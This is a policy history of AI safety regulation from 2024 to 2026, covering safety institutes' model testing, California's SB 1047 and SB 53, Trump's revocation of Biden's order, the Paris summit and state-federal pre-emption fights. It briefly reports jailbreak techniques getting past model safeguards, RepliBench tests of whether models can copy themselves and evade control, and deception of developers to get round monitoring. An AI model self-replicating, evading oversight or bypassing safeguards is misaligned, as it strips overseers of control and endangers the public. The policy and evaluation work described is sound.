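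The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The largest sum listed in NIST's fact sheet on the meeting (2024) was more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on synthetic content, such as AI-made sexual images and impersonations. These harms are serious but have little to do with mass death or loss of control. A new American taskforce took on catastrophic misuse. In it, the US institute would work with the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers.

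For their first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 on public benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, to learn whether their results would match. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9 percent in mathematics, while the American team scored it at 96.4 percent. After comparing their code, the teams traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how long they let it reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent. On a reading test, different prompts produced scores from 73.3 to 82.7.

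The institutes knew the mathematics problems were too easy to reveal anything about danger, but the result matters for the Seoul thresholds. If a company may release a model that scores below a set line on a test of biological knowledge, a six-point difference due to how testers read the answers could determine whether the model can be released.

The institutes also tested models before release. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. The first joint American and British test was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5 percent of the American team's 40 hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. With access to biological software, it sometimes beat human experts on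 research questions. Both institutes found that known tricks routinely got around its safeguards.

Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October. The institutes did not call the model too dangerous to release, and they cautioned that their results were preliminary. The institutes could not have delayed the release. In December they published a similar test of OpenAI's o1.

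### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have made several of these voluntary practices mandatory. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. In the final text, a "covered model" was one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same number as in Biden's order, and whose training computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that adapted somebody else's covered model would have become responsible for the result only if the adaptation used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million.

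In 2024 the two main tests came to nearly the same thing. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of capacity performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so the threshold amounts to

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{7} \text{ chip-hours},$$

or about $139 million at $2 an hour. If the price of computation halved, the same model would cost about $69 million and drop out of the law. The cost test thus kept the law from catching more and more companies as computation got cheaper.

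The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as one of four things that a covered model causes or materially enables:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
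- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that anyone could easily find elsewhere did not count. The third item covers much of what the pessimists feared, although it does not require the model to have goals of its own.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down fully. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable. Because that rule covered a company's own use of the model, it would have addressed some of the dangers inside laboratories that the EU's 2022 text had exempted.

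According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have required yearly outside audits of each developer and given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It would also have barred developers from punishing employees who reported a danger to the authorities. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and small companies.

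SB 1047 would have penalized developers for failing to take reasonable care or to carry out a specific duty. Press reports often oversimplified this by saying that the bill made companies liable for the harm their models did. A developer that had met both requirements would not have owed a penalty if someone misused its model. Only the state's attorney general could have sued under these provisions. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million, compared with $10,000 under the law that Biden's order relied on.

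### Amendments, arguments and votes

Wiener had amended the bill substantially by then. An early version, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, also covered models below the compute threshold if they were likely to perform as well as models above it. Wiener later dropped that clause and added the $100 million test, which reassured start-ups. He also dropped a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could show that their model lacked dangerous capabilities, and he limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, because developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded.

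The largest concessions came in August, after criticism from Anthropic among others. Wiener dropped the proposed state agency for frontier models and kept only the board, inside an existing agency. Developers would no longer risk perjury charges over what they told the state. They would have to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Most importantly, the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for a careless safety plan before it led to harm or an imminent threat, though courts could still order a company to comply.

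MIRI would presumably say that last change weakened the bill, since money paid after a catastrophe is little use against extinction. But the bill kept the duties to plan, test, submit to audits and withhold an unreasonably dangerous model. On the scale of responses, the final version still combined a duty to test with an enforceable limit. That limit mostly applied after training, so it was much less than the halt MIRI wanted.

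Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk said the decision was tough but favoured passing the bill. Wiener's best argument was that the large developers had already promised to test for severe risks and publish safety plans, and that the law would only stop them from quietly dropping those promises.

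Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle AI risks with national security implications, and that a state law might drive companies out of California. Congress was not close to passing such a law, and Wiener replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they had their offices. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley with a long record on technology policy, objected that the science of testing was too immature to support the law. The institutes' trouble with school mathematics problems that autumn gives her objection some support, although a standard of reasonable care can become stricter as tests improve.

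The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li worried most about the bill's effect on open models, which university researchers depend on and whose weights anyone can download and change. A developer cannot take back weights it has released, but the bill would still have required it to take reasonable care over what others might do with them after cheap modifications. The amendments reduced this problem without removing it, and a cautious company might well have kept its next model closed. People who fear misuse would see that as the bill working as intended, while those who fear that a few companies will control AI would see it as a serious drawback. I think neither group could have persuaded the other by pointing to the bill's text.

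Legislators were less divided than the industry. The Senate had passed its version in May by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly approved the amended bill on 28 August. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, while FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 members in favour. Assembly members may add their votes after the roll call if this doesn't change the outcome, which probably explains the difference. The Senate accepted the amendments the next day. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, so even the higher count was six votes short.

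### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. But he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing.

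The first complaint describes the bill's text correctly. The protein model ESM3 was far below the bill's threshold, and unlike Biden's order, SB 1047 set no lower threshold for biological models. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a strong general-purpose model that also fell below the threshold. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. From 2027 a California agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor, so it could not have brought a model with such a low training cost under the law.

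The complaint is a much weaker reason for a veto. A legislature can extend a law that covers large models to include small dangerous ones, whereas the veto left both uncovered. Wiener's early version of the bill would have covered some cheaper models through its performance clause, but he gave up that coverage to reassure start-ups. Newsom was therefore criticising a narrowness that many of the bill's opponents had wanted. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

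Size is also a practical measure because a developer knows its computing budget before training, and Biden used it for that reason. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agrees that regulating capabilities would be more direct but accepts computation as a stand-in for them. The bill used size only to decide which developers had to look for danger, and their further duties depended on the risk they found.

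Newsom's second complaint fits other AI harms better than catastrophic ones. A biased model does more damage in a hospital than in a video game, but someone seeking help with a pathogen would probably use an ordinary chat window, and a model might escape control before anyone had deployed it. The bill also did not regulate basic functions. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under it. Newsom had a point about the developer, who would have had to pay for audits even if its large model proved harmless, because the amendments had removed the exemption for that case. In the blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi answers that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

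Newsom asked Li and other experts to help California develop a different approach, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. In the weeks around the veto he also signed several other AI bills. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* mentions two that protect performers, a well-organised constituency in California, from digital imitations of themselves. Signing those two bills fits Yudkowsky's 2013 expectation that politicians would answer advances in AI with policies that already had political backing. The legislature's vote on SB 1047 fits less well, since large majorities in both houses voted for a bill about mass casualties from systems that did not yet exist.

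### Congress, London and the two presidents

Chuck Schumer and three other US senators published a roadmap for AI policy on 15 May, after holding nine closed forums, including the one on doomsday scenarios. They wanted the government to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development. On catastrophic risk, they mostly asked Senate committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and decide when the government should require tests before release, but the committees never produced a law that did so.

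Before the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won, the King's Speech, which lists a government's plans for the coming session, said that ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not name a bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a law would come in 2025, make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, and put the AI Safety Institute on an independent footing. The law would have given British testers the legal access to models that they lacked. By the end of 2024 ministers had not published a draft or opened a consultation.

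President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October shows how closely linked safety and competition had become. He made the American institute the industry's main contact for voluntary safety testing and told it to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and other officials to protect the country's lead in chips and computing power. Barnett and Scher would find something to like in the testing measures, but the other instructions resemble the national race they regard as dangerous.

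On 16 November Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already taken this position in 2022, but China had not. This went further than the cabinet-level talk that Yudkowsky had imagined in 2021, since the presidents of the two leading AI powers agreed on a specific limit. The limit was easy to accept because neither president wanted a machine to make that decision, and they agreed on no way to check compliance. It also did not restrict how powerful an AI either country could build.

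## January to June 2025: the order revoked, the Paris summit and the renamed institutes

At the start of 2025, the United States had a presidential order on AI safety and an AI safety institute, Britain had an institute too, and France was preparing the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. By June the order had been revoked, France had dropped "safety" from the summit's title, and the American and British governments had dropped the word from their institutes' names. Some of these changes ended real duties, but others changed little besides the wording.

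### What the revocation stopped

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office on 20 January. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he cancelled in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Trump's opening explanation covers diversity programmes, migration and climate policy, but not AI.

People disagreed at once about how much the revocation mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) described an immediate halt to key safety and transparency requirements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* found little substantive impact, because agencies had essentially completed their tasks. Each was right about a different part of the order. Biden had mostly told agencies to study AI and write guidance, and revoking the order did not undo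 the reports they had already written. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) noted that by the end of 2024 agencies reported meeting every deadline except a few that fell in 2025.

The reporting duty for large models was different because Biden had meant it to continue. On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Model developers and owners of very large computing clusters would have reported every quarter on their activities and their plans for the next six months. A company no longer covered by the rule would have kept filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

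The department never finalized this rule. Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped it, along with the proposed rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The binding duty of 2023 had therefore produced one compulsory survey and a draft rule. Little is publicly known about what officials learned from the survey, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) noted that the same was true of how the confidential exchanges worked.

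But Biden's reporting duty lapsed just as companies were starting to cross its thresholds. Four weeks after the revocation, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which by outside estimates took several times the $10^{26}$ operations that would have triggered the duty. xAI had trained it on a cluster that started with about 100,000 H100 chips, roughly the size at which the owner would also have had to report the cluster.

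Trump could have restored the survey without asking Congress. The Commerce Department had relied on Defense Production Act powers that an earlier president had delegated to it, and that delegation was not among the 78 items. The department had also justified its proposal in terms that an administration keen on competition could accept, since it wanted the information partly to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of such models for defence.

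### The replacement order

Three days later Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and told them to find actions taken under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind those actions. He also wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

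Trump gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The April replacements dropped Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI for a single one, "high-impact". Agencies still had to test such systems before use and keep them under human oversight. In December, Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) had suggested that repeal might be "more of a rebrand". That was largely correct for the government's own use of AI, but wrong for the reporting duty, which had no replacement.

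In May the Commerce Department also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had issued five days before he left office. The rule would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It also added a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department announced the rescission on 13 May, two days before companies were due to start complying. It said in the same announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that it was strengthening other controls on chip exports.

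The rule was meant mainly to preserve the American lead, so it is a doubtful example of a safety measure. But it would have made chip buyers in many countries account for where their chips were, which anybody who wants an off switch needs to know.

### What the Paris text left out

The French summit, held on 10 and 11 February, was called the AI Action Summit, whereas Bletchley had been the AI Safety Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an event with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to present France as a place to invest, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

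At Bletchley, governments had warned of catastrophic harm and of problems in controlling AI, expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and written that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The Paris statement contains nothing equivalent. Transformer's *Leaked* published a full draft dated 30 January, and the final version kept the passages relevant here. In Paris, governments wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities. They commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". The statement's other subjects were unequal access, jobs, energy use and market concentration.

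These are legitimate subjects for a summit, but governments had moved on to them without having dealt with catastrophic risk at the previous two. In Seoul they had agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, and aimed to have proposals ready to consider before Paris. Transformer found no mention of thresholds in the draft, and no plan for producing them later.

The organisers seem to have made this choice knowingly. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for RUSI, a London defence think tank.

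### Two refusals to sign

About 60 governments, including China's, signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The Law Gazette reported that the US government declined to give its reasons. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, leaving catastrophic risk out of the statement did not address their objections.

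The British government had the opposite complaint. A spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

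Some doubted the government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following the Americans, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Yet Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British safety institute, had told Transformer beforehand that if Washington refused to sign such a text, London should strongly consider refusing too. Ministers may have found the text empty and also been glad not to stand apart from Trump. Their complaint about security was at least accurate, and Campos and Touzet took it as a sign that Britain might defend what it had begun at Bletchley.

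### Vance's speech and the scientists' report

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He did not reject every safety concern, but thought governments should focus on the opportunity. He also suspected that large companies asking for safety rules may be protecting themselves from competitors.

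*US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Vance attacked the EU's online privacy rules and its law on harmful content, which he said imposed unacceptable costs on smaller firms. Neither law has much to do with weapons or loss of control. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported the speech mainly as an attack on Europe, which seems fair. Still, his view of safety differed plainly from the previous administration's. At the time of Bletchley, Kamala Harris had stretched the word "existential" to cover more kinds of harm, whereas Vance treated worry about safety as an obstacle to building. He left before Ursula von der Leyen spoke. She also wanted to cut red tape, and she announced €50 billion of European money for AI.

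The first International AI Safety Report was the only product of the Bletchley summit that was ready for Paris. Bengio and about 100 other experts published it in late January. They agreed that existing general-purpose systems could not escape human control, but disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was within the next several years. The report contained no policy recommendations, so a government could have welcomed it without committing itself to anything.

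The Paris summit's organisers mostly kept catastrophic risk off the main stage. Campos and Touzet write that the organisers sidelined the scientists and gave companies no slot in the programme to follow up on the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, which were due on the summit's first day. Bengio instead went from one side event to another, and CSIS found lively discussion of loss of control at these events. China used the summit to announce its counterpart to the Western safety institutes, though CSIS notes that it works differently.

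Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign the statement because it was so vague. Two countries refused to sign, but neither then proposed a stronger statement.

### Europe drops its liability proposal

On the summit's second day, the European Commission adopted a work programme that listed its AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. In most of Europe a victim has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is difficult when the decision came from a model the victim cannot inspect.

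The directive would have let courts order the company behind a high-risk system to hand over evidence. If a victim showed that the company had broken a relevant duty, and that this had probably influenced what the system did, the court would have presumed the causal link unless the company disproved it. The Commission explained that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among legislators, and it formally withdrew the proposal that autumn.

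Victims could still seek compensation without proving fault, because in 2024 the EU had revised its law on defective products to cover software, including AI. Member states have until December 2026 to apply the revised law. It covers death, injury and damage to property, but not, for example, a biased decision about a loan. The withdrawn directive could have covered discrimination as well, so people with ordinary complaints about algorithms probably lost the most from its withdrawal.

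The loss was modest for catastrophic risk. The threat of lawsuits can make a developer more careful about accidents it expects to survive, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The AI Act, the main European law on AI, was also still taking effect. Its first bans, on practices such as social scoring, had applied since 2 February, a week before leaders gathered in Paris.

### London changes "safety" to "security"

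Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after his government refused to sign the Paris statement. He said its work would not change. The institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

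The change did narrow the institute's remit. Its plans when it opened in 2023 included studying AI's effects on society, and people worried about biased algorithms had hoped it would address their concerns. They had long complained that talk of extinction crowded those concerns out, and the new name strengthened that complaint. People worried mainly about catastrophe lost much less, and in some ways they gained, because the change settled an argument over priorities in favour of the most severe harms.

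The institute still studied loss of control after adding "security" to its name, which is a problem for the pessimists. The word suggests an enemy, such as a terrorist or a hostile state, and loss of control needs no enemy, so an institute that took the name literally might have studied only misuse. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without permission. The tests cover steps such as renting computers, obtaining a model's weights and passing identity checks. The best models did well on many of these steps, but the institute did not think they could yet manage the whole sequence.

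In July the institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its partners included Canada's safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and grants could be up to £1 million each. By early 2026 more partners had joined, including OpenAI, and the fund had grown to £27 million. Even the initial amount was larger than the $11 million that governments and foundations had promised at the 2024 San Francisco meeting for research on synthetic content. Britain had dropped "safety" from the institute's name, but it was putting new money into the technical problem that MIRI had worked on for years.

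The institute's resources did not shrink either. It had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 and over 100 by the end of 2025. It reported funding of about £66 million a year, far more than its American counterpart had. But it gained no legal power. Ministers did not introduce the bill Kyle had promised for 2025, so the institute still depended on companies to give it access voluntarily.

### Washington's new centre

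The American institute had survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up under its own long-standing powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation explained this in January and predicted "at the very least, a new name" for it. The group also noted that the institute was popular with industry. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir were among more than 45 organisations that had asked Congress to give it a firm basis in law.

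Reuters reported that nobody from the US AI Safety Institute would travel to Paris with Vance. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. That month its parent body, NIST, was expected to dismiss hundreds of recent hires. Much of the institute's staff had been hired recently, but the eventual cuts were much smaller than expected. In March WIRED reported that the institute had sent its outside partners a new research agreement that omitted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce ideological bias in models.

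On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre was to remain at NIST, help industry write voluntary standards, sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, and examine models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those duties closely resemble the old institute's, and the announcement gave the centre no new legal powers or funding.

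Lutnick also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and malign influence, compare them with American ones, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. He did not mention loss of control, and the "demonstrable" standard suits that danger poorly because it may not be possible to demonstrate it until it is too late. The change of purpose was therefore greater in Washington than in London, where the institute gave up some work on social harms but expanded its research on control.

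The centre's study of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that September, reflects its new mix of testing for risks and promoting American AI. Testers found that when they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The finding is useful to anyone worried about misuse, and Lutnick also presented the study as evidence that American AI was ahead.

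### An "AI safety winter"?

Campos and Touzet published their warning of an "AI safety winter" soon after Paris. The phrase recalls the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s, when disappointed funders stopped paying for AI research. They called the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide, but argued that a winter should and could be averted. They pointed to technical progress shown at the side events, promising early drafts of an EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Britain's continued funding of research. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) quoted a New York Times journalist's remark that the summit had "sidelined" AI "doomers" in favour of a sunnier view.

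Britain's money and researchers did not disappear in 2025, so it had no winter in that sense. The two institutes also kept testing models. Both examined Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release in February, and in May they jointly tested Claude Opus 4 for catastrophic risks, including dangerous autonomy. In July, the renamed American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

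This record is better than the word "winter" or Vance's speech would suggest, but it depended entirely on the companies. Like any software maker, OpenAI had a commercial reason to want such flaws found. A company has much less reason to welcome a finding that it should not release its best model, and none of these published tests led to one. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it only weeks later, neither institute had the power to object. Biden's reporting rule would have required Google to tell the government about any such model above the threshold while it was still in training, though it would not have let officials delay the release.

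## Rules made after the retreat, July 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it, so the clause would have left hardly anyone in the United States able to make binding rules for frontier models. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

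The margin is weak evidence of what senators thought about the risk of extinction from AI. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final push against the clause, worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Others opposed Washington overriding state laws on any subject. But the vote let state legislators keep writing laws about catastrophic risk, and California and New York both did so before the end of the year.

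### What the federal plan kept

On 23 July 2025, Trump's advisers published the action plan he had ordered in January. Its title begins with "Winning the Race", and most of its 90 or so recommendations are about building data centres faster, removing regulations and selling American AI abroad. A few deal with catastrophic risk, and they are more specific than one would expect from Vance's speech in Paris.

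The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and that this is a problem where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems. It also called for CAISI, the renamed American institute, to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, which would make it harder to turn a chatbot's advice into a pathogen.

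On the scale of responses, the plan is a statement that also gives work to existing public bodies, and it put no duty on any AI developer. It covers misuse much better than loss of control, although the research on control would help with both. The plan also recommended withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, so states were still under pressure three weeks after the Senate vote.

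### California and New York

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills and based the second largely on advice from the experts Newsom convened after the veto. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, which they did early in 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
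|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Yearly revenue at which the main duties start | Over 500 million dollars | Over 500 million dollars |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Much the same, plus registration with a new state office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
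| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Biden's order had a similar clause about evading control, which lapsed with the order. Eight months later, SB 53 put the idea back into binding American law.

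It also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, including unreleased models. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The law provides no way to stop a model's development or release. Wiener left out SB 1047's yearly audits, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Each developer writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the change with a reason. The main gain over the Seoul promises is that a company now breaks the law if it ignores its published framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. The $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent. It is 0.2 percent of a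 year's sales for a company at the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. Bad publicity and the law's protection for employees who report dangers are probably stronger deterrents.

The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. In both states, legislators voted for an enforceable limit, but a Democratic governor would accept only a duty to disclose.

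Other states also took up the subject, including Illinois with SB 315. In Utah, the Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that used the same computation threshold as California's and required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

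### The president against the states

After the Senate vote, opponents of state AI laws tried to add pre-emption to the yearly defence bill, but Congress left it out of that too. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he instead told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later.

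Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the federal measures that followed. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already overridden by federal law. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, replied that the commission has no authority to override them. By late November neither measure had become a statute.

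Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. The 2024 Act was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the Utah bill was the clearer loss for efforts to address catastrophic risk. SB 53 stayed in force throughout.

In Congress, the argument moved from whether to pre-empt the states to how much. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia told a panel that "three years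 is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

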